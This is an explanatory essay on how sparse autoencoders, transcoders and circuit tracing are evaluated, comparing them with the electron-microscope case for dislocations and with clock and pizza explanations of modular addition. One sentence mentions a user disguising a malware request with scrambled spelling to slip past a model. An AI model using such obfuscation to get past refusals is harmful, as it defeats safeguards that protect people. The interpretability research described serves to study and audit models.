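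At the largest model size, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The test can give low scores, since scores were near chance in a control that gave the network different random numbers each time the same word appeared. Random networks also scored relatively low at the smallest model size.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been true. A random network still keeps different words distinct, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on only one word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, features generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The standard score didn't detect this difference. Heap and colleagues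 say that SAEs may still capture things in trained networks that random ones lack.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first made artificial activations that fit the theory behind SAEs exactly. Each set of activations was a sum of about 20 features from a pool of 3,200, and each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right level of sparsity. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations did contain enough information to find them.

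When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation. TopK now found 43% of the features, and the other designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is expected, because a rare feature contributes little to the total reconstruction error. An SAE can therefore give a wrong list even if features are directions, add up and are sparse.

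Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while restricting what the SAEs could learn. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, first with the JumpReLU design and then with BatchTopK. The editing test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as the language people speak there.

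| What the SAE could learn | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | About 0.72 |
| Directions, but only close to random starting values | 0.79 | About 0.73 |
| When features are active, with random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Directions, with random patterns of activity | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The SAE with directions close to random scored 0.88 on ease of description, compared with 0.90 for the full version. With entirely random directions, the best single feature for a concept such as sentiment predicted it about as well as the best one in the full version. Among more than 70,000 features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

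These baselines are less random than they sound. "Close to random" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a trained direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction that training favours. That is a lot of learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The SAEs with fully random parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on descriptions and single-concept tests, but weaker evidence against relying on reconstruction and editing.

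### Replacing part of a network

An SAE describes what a layer contains, but not how the network computed it. In 2024, researchers began to use transcoders to study that computation. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as SAEs in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

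A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended the idea to whole networks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the input at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are:

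a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = V(1→ℓ)·a(1) + V(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + V(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Transcoders are trained to minimise the error in every layer's output plus a penalty on active features, so they keep the SAE assumptions that features are directions, that they add together, and that only a few are active at once.

Putting these predictions in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Agreement by chance would be very rare, so the transcoder captured a lot, but the replacement model still often fails to predict what the original will do.

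To explain a particular answer, they therefore correct the replacement model for that prompt by adding each layer's missing error back in and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model's activations and outputs then exactly match the original's. The correction would produce this match for any transcoder, however bad, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the explanation.

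An attribution graph drawn from the corrected model shows how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours answers ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95.

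### Checks in the original network

Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs by changing the activity of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the activity on the last-digit path fell, while the path for the rough size was mostly unaffected, as the graph predicts. The graph can't explain the exact answers, though. The model answered 98, which looks like a 6 becoming a 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give 92.

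They also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged considerably over more layers.

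The tests of individual graphs were fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also held the attention patterns fixed, so the graphs can't explain why the model moves information from one word to another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

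### The same outputs from a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows on a very small scale how a transcoder can match a network's outputs while computing them differently. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, dealing with each number separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Most of the training inputs are random, with many zeros, and the transcoder learns the two features for each number correctly. Olah then repeats one input many times, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learns an extra feature for p as a whole:

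y = p·ReLU(λ·(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in x. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. For the input p, the sum is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and correctly outputs p. For most other inputs the sum is below 2 and the feature is off. The network has no such feature and treats p like any other input. But without this feature, handling p correctly takes three active features, one for each number, so the sparsity penalty favours the wrong mechanism. Olah found that such features appeared only when the data contained repetition and the loss penalised activity, and that the effect depended on the product of the two.

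A small change to p reveals the difference, if the new feature is the only one active nearby:

| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

In the network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, all three depend on all three.

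Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the network at p, the first three rows and columns have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while for the transcoder all nine of these entries are 1. Olah adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Here that squared difference is 6, because six entries are each wrong by 1. Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation in a large model, so the method compares how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same result on average. In effect, the transcoder is also trained to match how the network responds to interventions.

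With this term, the feature for p disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off. Olah presents the result as preliminary and mentions two problems. A transcoder could learn to manipulate its Jacobian without using the right mechanism. Also, in a network with superposition, part of the Jacobian is a side effect of features sharing neurons, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

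A large transcoder has to reproduce a network's activations at every layer as well as its final output, which should leave it little room to compute that output differently. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint because they can skip steps. If a network computes u in one layer and uses it to compute v in the next, a cross-layer feature can read the original input and write v directly, so v no longer depends on u in the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds this in a small model with known logic, where the transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour.

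Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model. On a prompt for the country that goes with Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version leaves out this reinforcement. Its graphs are much easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 in their comparison, but the network may actually take some of the missing steps.

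### Discoveries that don't depend on the theory

A defender of these tools can accept all of this and still use them to find hypotheses. Where a hypothesis came from doesn't matter if someone can test it without relying on the same assumptions. With the addition paths, for example, Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoder to decide what to change, but the original model produced the answer 98. Other researchers had reached broadly similar conclusions about addition by studying single neurons, without a transcoder.

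Ameisen and colleagues also used addition to check their own labels. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when each feature was active, and found numerous mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it is active only when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and many other sums also end in 5. For most features nobody can list all the relevant inputs, and they suspect that the labels for those features are worse.

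This defence seems right for claims about what a tool has found, but it doesn't work for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so verify that it will never lie. If an SAE can't represent a certain kind of concept, the list will omit it and researchers will have no result to test. Transcoders do give some warning, because attribution graphs show the part of the computation that the features fail to explain. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph for those words was unexplained error.

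Olah distinguishes this concern about truth from a concern about simplicity. If a network stores the days of the week in a circle and an SAE describes the circle with many separate directions, the description is clumsy but may still be accurate. Describing the wrong mechanism is more serious, because the description's predictions can fail when the inputs change.

### Practice in 2026

SAEs and transcoders remain standard tools despite these results. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied circuit tracing to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025), and Anthropic released tools for using the method on models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups.

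Evaluation has become broader. SAEBench, which Ghosh and colleagues call the standard benchmark for SAEs, combines tests of reconstruction, description, editing and other abilities. But training on more data consistently improved few of its scores, and SAEs trained on a hundredth of the data sometimes did better than those trained on all of it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that anyone making claims about individual features also check whether those features reappear in another SAE. Korznikov and colleagues want new designs to beat SAEs with random parts by a clear margin. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so such comparisons are practical for models of this size. Checking a replacement model is harder, because there are interventions to try on every feature and layer, and the errors grow with each layer between the change and its effect.

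## Alan Chalmers on dislocations seen through the electron microscope

Physicists had a similar problem in the 1950s when they used electron microscopes to look for dislocations, line-shaped defects in crystals that some scientists still doubted existed. To recognise a dislocation in an image, they needed a theory of how the microscope forms images of crystals. Alan Chalmers (2003), in *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science*, uses this case to ask whether an instrument can test one theory when interpreting its output requires another.

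The need for a theory of the microscope threatens the test in two ways. If an image contradicts a hypothesis, defenders of the hypothesis can blame the microscope, as Duhem's argument allows. If an image agrees with the hypothesis, the theory used to read the image may have guaranteed the agreement. Alan Chalmers accepts that the physicists relied on the theory of the microscope, but he argues that they could still make a strong case for their results and for the theories of dislocations and the microscope at the same time.

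### An experiment that could not fail

In his textbook *What is this thing called Science?*, Alan Chalmers describes a school experiment that really was circular. His pupils passed a current through a coil hanging between the poles of a magnet and plotted how far the coil turned against the current shown on an ammeter. A straight line was supposed to show that the turn is proportional to the current. But the ammeter also contained a coil between the poles of a magnet, and its evenly spaced scale was correct only if the same proportionality held.

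Suppose the deflection were really proportional to the square of the current. Currents of 1, 2 and 3 would turn both coils by 1, 4 and 9 units. The pupils would read the currents as 1, 4 and 9, plot them against deflections of 1, 4 and 9, and get a straight line. The graph would look the same under almost any law the two coils shared, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The pupils could have avoided this by measuring the current with a device that works differently. Alan Chalmers argues that every experiment presupposes some theory, but it doesn't have to be the theory under test. He also points out that once the apparatus is running, the experimenter's theories can't make the needle move.

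A test can also be weak without being circular. Another class measured how light bends as it enters a different material. The pupils allowed for such large errors that their results fitted several incorrect laws from antiquity and the Middle Ages as well as Snell's law, the correct one. Alan Chalmers uses this to illustrate the philosopher Deborah Mayo's rule that an experiment supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false.

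### Why physicists expected dislocations

A crystal is a regular stack of planes of atoms, and a metal bends permanently when some of these planes slide over others. If every atom in a plane had to slide at once, metals would be far stronger than they are. In 1934, Egon Orowan, Michael Polanyi and G. I. Taylor independently proposed that the sliding happens a little at a time, through the movement of dislocations.

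The simplest kind of dislocation is the edge of an extra half-plane of atoms that ends inside the crystal. It can move through the crystal one row of atoms at a time, which takes little force, and it leaves a small step when it reaches the surface. Kelly (2012), in *Lawrence Bragg's interest in the deformation of metals*, credits the physicist Lawrence Bragg with comparing this to moving a heavy carpet by making a ruck in it and pushing the ruck along.

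According to Kelly, the main experimental evidence for dislocations was at first Bragg's soap-bubble model. Up to 100,000 bubbles of equal size clung together in regular rows, and dislocations visibly moved through them. This showed how dislocations would behave, but not that metals contained any. Mines Albi, a French engineering school, credits Hedges and Mitchell with the first observation in a real crystal, a silver halide, around 1950. But according to Humphreys, in *Professor Sir Peter Hirsch FRS (1925-2025)*, dislocations were still controversial when Hirsch and his student Michael Whelan found direct evidence of them.

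### How a dislocation becomes a dark line

The microscope sends a beam of electrons through a metal foil between 10 and 500 nanometres thick. Electrons behave as waves, and planes of atoms at certain angles to the beam deflect them strongly. An aperture blocks the deflected electrons, so the parts of the foil that deflect the most electrons look dark (Orlov, Usikov and Utevskii, 1962, *Electron-Microscope Observation of Dislocations in Metals*).

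Near a dislocation, the planes bend. On one side, the bending usually brings them closer to the angle at which they deflect electrons strongly, while on the other side it takes them further away. The dislocation therefore appears as a dark line a few tens of nanometres to one side of its actual position.

The displaced atoms affect the image by shifting the phase of the deflected waves:

α = 2π g·R

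Here R is the displacement of the atoms from their normal positions. The vector g is perpendicular to the planes that deflect the beam, and its length is 1 divided by the distance between those planes. If atoms move perpendicular to the planes by half that distance, α is π, so the waves they scatter are exactly out of step with those from undisturbed atoms. If they move parallel to the planes, g·R is 0 and the image doesn't change. A dislocation can therefore be invisible at one tilt of the foil and visible at another. Someone who assumed that the image showed dislocations exactly where they are would put every one in slightly the wrong place and miss some of them.

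### What the Cambridge group saw in aluminium

In 1956, Hirsch, Whelan and Robert Horne examined aluminium foil that had been heavily beaten and reheated to 350 °C. The foil contained slightly misaligned regions about a micrometre or more across, and most of the dislocations lay in the boundaries between them. There were about 10 billion dislocations per square centimetre.

The most striking observation was that the dislocations moved. Dudarev, in *Principles of Electron Diffraction Imaging of Defects and Dislocations*, dates the observation to the afternoon of 3 May, when Whelan and Horne saw "short-line features dashing about". The lines moved along aluminium's slip planes, the planes along which the metal deforms, sometimes quickly and sometimes in slow jerks. They often switched from one slip plane to another, as the theory allows for one type of dislocation. Kelly notes that another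 researcher, Bollmann, observed moving dislocations at the same time.

The microscope probably caused the dislocations to move. Orlov and colleagues report that the movement began a minute or two after the beam reached the foil. Researchers first suspected heat, but later work showed that the beam warmed a thin foil by only 10–20 °C, which was too little to cause the movement. Most then thought that the beam made a layer of oxide or carbon grow on the foil and that this layer put the foil under stress, though they had no direct evidence.

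A sceptic could therefore object that the moving lines were only an effect of the beam on the foil and didn't show how metals bend. Berghezan and Fourdeux answered this by stretching aluminium inside the microscope. As dislocations left the crystal, steps appeared and grew at the edges of the foil. These steps corresponded to the slip lines that people had long seen on deformed metal with ordinary microscopes.

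### Supporting three claims together

These experiments and the ones that followed suggest how a case for all three claims could work:

1. Establish that the lines are a repeatable result. Bollmann's independent observation helps here, and so does the Cambridge group's film of the moving lines.
2. Rule out other sources of lines. Bends and changes in thickness also produce dark lines, but these usually move a long way when the foil tilts slightly. The image of a dislocation stays where it is, fades, or jumps sideways by about twice its width.
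3. Test predictions of the theory of dislocations. The lines should move along slip planes and leave steps at the surface. Nothing in the theory of the microscope requires this.
4. Test predictions of the theory of the microscope. If the foil tilts so that two sets of planes deflect strongly, each dislocation should appear as two lines. A separate diffraction pattern shows when this happens, and the lines do double. The sideways shift is also about the size that the theory predicts.
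5. Test the theory of the microscope where there are no dislocations. It predicts light and dark bands in a perfect crystal of uneven thickness, and microscopists see them.

A simple calculation shows how one match can support two theories. Suppose someone gives the theory of dislocations and the theory of the microscope a probability of 0.5 each, independently of one another. Suppose also that the lines have a probability of 0.9 of behaving as predicted if both theories are true, and 0.1 otherwise. If the lines do behave as predicted:

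P(both true) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

The probability of each theory on its own rises to about 0.83, even though nobody had established the theory of the microscope first. If the lines had behaved differently, each theory would have fallen to about 0.36, and this test alone wouldn't have shown which was wrong, though the fourth and fifth steps help with that. In the school experiment, a straight line was just as likely if the theory was false, so the result couldn't change any of the probabilities.

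The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. That figure seems reasonable because an unrelated flaw in the microscope could easily produce dark lines, but it would be a strange coincidence if they followed the slip planes of aluminium.

The theory of the microscope also had some failures. The simpler version, which assumes that the deflected beam is weak, couldn't explain why some dislocations looked white or zigzagged. Orlov and colleagues blamed the theory and expected a more complete version to solve the problem. They had a reason besides the failures themselves, because physicists already knew that the assumption breaks down in thicker foils and at certain angles. Howie and Whelan published equations that don't rely on the assumption in 1961.

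### How much theory an observer needs

Some philosophers think that observers can trust a microscope without knowing much about how it works. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking disputes the view that only theory gives us a reason to believe what a lens shows. In one of his examples, which Alan Chalmers retells in his textbook, technicians shrink a grid of labelled squares until it is too small to see. If a microscope then shows the grid with its labels, that's strong evidence that it magnifies reliably, because people made the grid and know what it looks like.

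In the same example, a biologist puts blood platelets on such a grid and sees dense bodies in them with an electron microscope. He suspects that the instrument is producing them, but a fluorescence microscope, which works on different physical principles, shows the same bodies in the same squares. It would be a remarkable coincidence for both instruments to make the same mistake.

Physicists could check dislocations in a similar way. The DoITPoMS teaching page *Observing dislocations* describes a method that needs only a chemical and a light microscope. The chemical eats into a salt crystal faster where a dislocation meets the surface, leaving a visible pit. If someone drops grit onto the crystal before applying the chemical, the pits around each impact line up in particular directions, because dislocations move only along certain planes.

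Hacking's approach works well for showing that something is there but is less helpful for identifying it. Without a theory of the image, the Cambridge group could have shown that dark lines moved through aluminium, but would have had much less reason to call them dislocations. Chalmers's case is more useful for neural networks, because researchers can measure the activations exactly and mostly disagree about what they mean.

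The sociologist Harry Collins was more pessimistic. In *Changing Order* (1985), he described the "experimenters' regress", using early searches for gravitational waves as his main example. To know whether a detector works, scientists need to know whether it gives the right result. But if they don't know whether there are waves to detect, they need a working detector to learn the right result. Collins concluded that experiments alone can't settle such disputes, and that scientists end them partly through social negotiation.

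The regress is a serious problem when the only sign that an instrument works is that it gives the expected result. But microscopists could test the electron microscope without first agreeing that dislocations exist, by checking the bands in perfect crystals or comparing the number of lines with the diffraction pattern.

To avoid circularity, Peter Kosso argues, the theory needed to interpret an instrument should be independent of the theory under test. The electron microscope only partly meets this condition. The theory of the image comes from the physics of waves, while the theory of dislocations came from studying the strength of metals. But to calculate what a dislocation should look like, Orlov and colleagues take the positions of the displaced atoms from the theory of dislocations. The bands in perfect crystals are valuable partly because predicting them doesn't require that theory.

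When the two theories overlap, researchers can also calibrate the instrument. *Perspectival Instruments* (Creţu 2022) describes a 1989 proposal by Allan Franklin and colleagues to compare the instrument with one that scientists already trust, using both to measure something whose theory doesn't overlap with the theory of either instrument.

Swijtink, in *Theory of the Apparatus and Theory of the Phenomena*, describes a case that is harder to defend. Some microscopists use a beam so weak that a single exposure is usually too poor to interpret. A computer combines many exposures, and some programs start with an informed guess about the specimen's structure and correct it using the exposures. If the exposures contain too little information, the final image could keep features of the guess. A learned alignment map carries a similar risk, because researchers train it to make the network agree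 with an algorithm they chose beforehand.

### Readings that survive a change of theory

Even if an instrument passes these tests, scientists may later replace the theory behind it. Creţu asks whether its results would then lose their value because the instrument and its readings make sense only within the old framework. Her examples suggest that this is uncommon.

C. T. R. Wilson invented the cloud chamber, which makes the paths of charged particles visible, to study the atmosphere. Physicists then used it to study particles, and in 1932 Carl Anderson published a photograph of a positron taken with a similar device. Physics has changed a lot since then, but the photograph is still good evidence. Similarly, astronomers at Harvard classified stars from photographs of their spectra, aiming to record nature mechanically, without interpretation. A 1943 star atlas relied openly on trained judgement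 and used different instruments, but it still acknowledged the Harvard catalogue as its forerunner.

Creţu admits that two examples can't show that results always survive, and that scientists may interpret old data differently. *What is this thing called Science?* includes an example. Galileo measured the width of a star by hanging a cord at the distance where it just hid the star. Anyone who repeats the measurement today will get much the same result, but the apparent width comes from the atmosphere and other disturbances, not from the size of the star. A reading can therefore be repeatable for centuries while people are wrong about what it measures.

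The images of dislocations have lasted better. Physicists still counted the dark lines as dislocations after they replaced the simple theory of the image with a more accurate one. Dudarev reproduces a photograph from 1956 that Whelan first published 30 years later.

### Applying the argument to neural networks

These philosophers were writing about physical instruments, so applying their arguments to neural networks goes beyond what they claim. In some ways interpretability researchers are much better off than the Cambridge group. They can change any activation exactly, whereas the microscopists couldn't stop the beam from disturbing the foil. A network also gives the same activations each time it runs on the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers can rarely blame a failed prediction on noise.

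These advantages apply to the activations more than to what researchers read from them. Makelov and colleagues showed that an exact change to the activations can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Although the activations are repeatable, the tools that researchers train on them often aren't. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half of their features, as if two microscopes of the same model showed different defects in the same foil. A list of features from one SAE is less likely to last than the saved activations, which may still be useful after researchers abandon the SAE, just as the Harvard photographs outlasted the methods of the people who took them.

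Interpretability researchers also have several methods that they can compare, including probes, SAEs, patching and direct study of the weights. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two methods reports a feature 90% of the time when the network uses it, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio when both report the feature is:

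(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81

If the two methods always succeed and fail together, the ratio is only 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the second method adds nothing. Linear probes, linear alignment maps and SAEs all look for directions in activation space. If a network stores something in another form, all three may miss it or misdescribe it in similar ways, so the ratio when they agree is probably much less than 81. The evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers is better in this respect, because the single-neuron studies that broadly agree with it didn't use a transcoder.

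The most serious weakness is that SAEs rely on a theory about the networks they are used to study, namely that a network combines a few active features by adding their directions. Microscopists could test the theory of their instrument on perfect crystals, where nobody disputed what was there. Using an SAE's features as evidence for the theory behind SAEs would be much like using an ammeter, which assumes that deflection is proportional to current, to show that it is.

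Researchers can get around this by testing tools on data whose structure they already know, the equivalent of Hacking's grid. The results so far are not very reassuring, since most SAE designs failed when Korznikov and colleagues ran such a test. Hindupur and colleagues had more success predicting which structures each design would miss, so at least parts of the theory of these instruments can be tested.

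Explaining why an earlier instrument failed also helps. In the 1880s, Heinrich Hertz found that an electric field didn't deflect cathode rays, and concluded that they weren't charged particles. J. J. Thomson later removed more of the gas from the tube and did find a deflection. When he let the pressure rise to the level in Hertz's apparatus, the deflection disappeared, so he could explain Hertz's result as well as his own. Researchers could run a similar test when a new method finds a variable that linear tools missed. They could change how a network stores that variable and check that the linear tools find it only when it is stored linearly.

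When the Cambridge group saw the moving lines, they also had a 22-year-old theory to test. It had been developed to explain the strength of metals, and it implied where dislocations should move and what they should leave at the surface. An explanation of a neural network often comes from the same tool that supplies the first evidence for it, and researchers may choose a feature's label after seeing when the feature is active. Such an explanation can still be strongly supported, but only by correct predictions that the tool and its labels did not already guarantee. Wang and colleagues' extra mention of "Mary" tested such a prediction, because they could check the effect in GPT-2's answers without relying on any interpretation of its attention heads.

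## Modular addition and its successive explanations

To add two numbers modulo p, you add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Since 2023, researchers have given several explanations of how small neural networks do this task. The networks answer almost every question correctly, so all of the explanations match their answers. The explanations differ in how well they have held up, and in which parts other researchers kept when they replaced the rest.

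### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo p = 113. It receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It quickly memorised these but failed on the rest, and it learned to get nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

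According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works in three steps:

1. It turns a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p, and does the same for b. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
3. It scores each answer by how close its own angle is to the total:

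score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The right answer scores 1, but with p = 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side of it would score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for several frequencies, whose waves peak together only at the right answer. This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves with up to 56 frequencies, so finding waves is evidence only if there are very few of them. The network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs, had sizeable components at only six frequencies. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. Nanda and colleagues also found directions in the MLP's activations that followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which explained 93–98% of the variation along those directions.

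They then ablated particular waves, or replaced parts of the network with the waves their explanation predicts. The table gives the loss, which measures error. A network that scored all answers equally would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove one of the five frequencies from the scores | Much higher |
| Remove any other frequency from the scores | No worse |
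| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with waves of a single frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons that follow the summed angle | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the MLP directions that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

This is strong evidence that the network depends on these five frequencies and hardly at all on the others. It is weaker evidence for the second step, because there is another way to get from two points on a circle to the right answer.

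### Addition by averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer with p = 59. One could learn where to attend, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had fixed attention that weighted both numbers equally. Learned attention can multiply information from the two inputs, as the trigonometric identities require, but fixed attention can only add it. They found that the network with fixed attention used a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm. They named the earlier method the clock.

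The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but then averages the two points. Suppose p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The points are at 154° and 257°, and their midpoint is at 206°, 0.62 from the centre. Every pair of numbers whose sum is 1 modulo 7 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 26° or 206°. Doubling either angle gives 51°, the angle of the number 1. The network can double an angle using only absolute values, because cos(2t) is roughly |cos t| − |sin t|, and ReLU units can compute absolute values.

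Doubling the angle doesn't change the distance from the centre, so that distance ends up in the score:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For a = 3 and b = 5, the extra factor is |cos(−2π/7)|, or about 0.62:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Pizza score | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.14 |

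Both algorithms choose 1, which is correct. (It is a coincidence that the clock's scores for 0 and 2 are also 0.62.) But they disagree about how confident the network should be on different pairs with the same sum:

| Pair | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

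The points for 2 and 6 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines for different answers meet. A pizza network needs other frequencies to handle such pairs reliably. With k = 2, for example, the factor for 2 and 6 is 0.90.

### Measurements that separate the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embeddings at a time and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation for each of three circles, while the clock formula explained about 75%. With a single circle, this network got every answer wrong at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The accuracy of the network with learned attention didn't depend on a − b.

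They also defined two measures that don't require isolating a circle:

| Measure | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Distance irrelevance is how much the scores for right answers vary among pairs with the same a − b, divided by how much they vary among all pairs. It is 0 if a − b completely determines the score, as in the pizza formula. An exact clock would give all right answers the same score, so the measure would be 0 divided by 0. The value of 0.85 therefore reflects a real network's departures from the clock formula and shows that they have little to do with a − b.

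Gradient symmetry uses cosine similarity to compare how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a with how it responds to small changes in the embedding of b. In a pizza network, only the average of the embeddings matters, so the similarity is 1. In a clock, it is cos(2πk(a − b)/p), which is −0.22 for 3 and 5 and averages 0 over all pairs. The network with learned attention averaged 0.33, so it wasn't an exact clock either.

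The 75% fit shows how well a wrong formula can do here. If a network's scores followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain 8/π², or about 81%, of their variation. Nanda and colleagues found 95%, so their network's scores didn't follow the plain pizza formula. Their network's loss also fell when they kept only the waves they had predicted, but that doesn't favour the clock. In a pizza network, keeping only the part of the scores that fits the clock formula replaces the extra factor with its average, which is 0.64 in the example with p = 7. The factor for 2 and 6 would rise from 0.22 to 0.64, while the factor for 4 and 4 would fall from 1 to 0.64. The average loss would fall, because it depends mostly on the weakest pairs.

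Zhong and colleagues then mixed learned and fixed attention in varying proportions. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the clock and those with less the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the clock. Some networks may have used the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained.

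### Pizza networks with clock-like scores

Neither group had explained how the MLP doubles the angle. They had run it on every input and checked that it does. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for networks with fixed attention. Their explanation uses an integral over a full circle of values of φ, where w stands for 2πk/p:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

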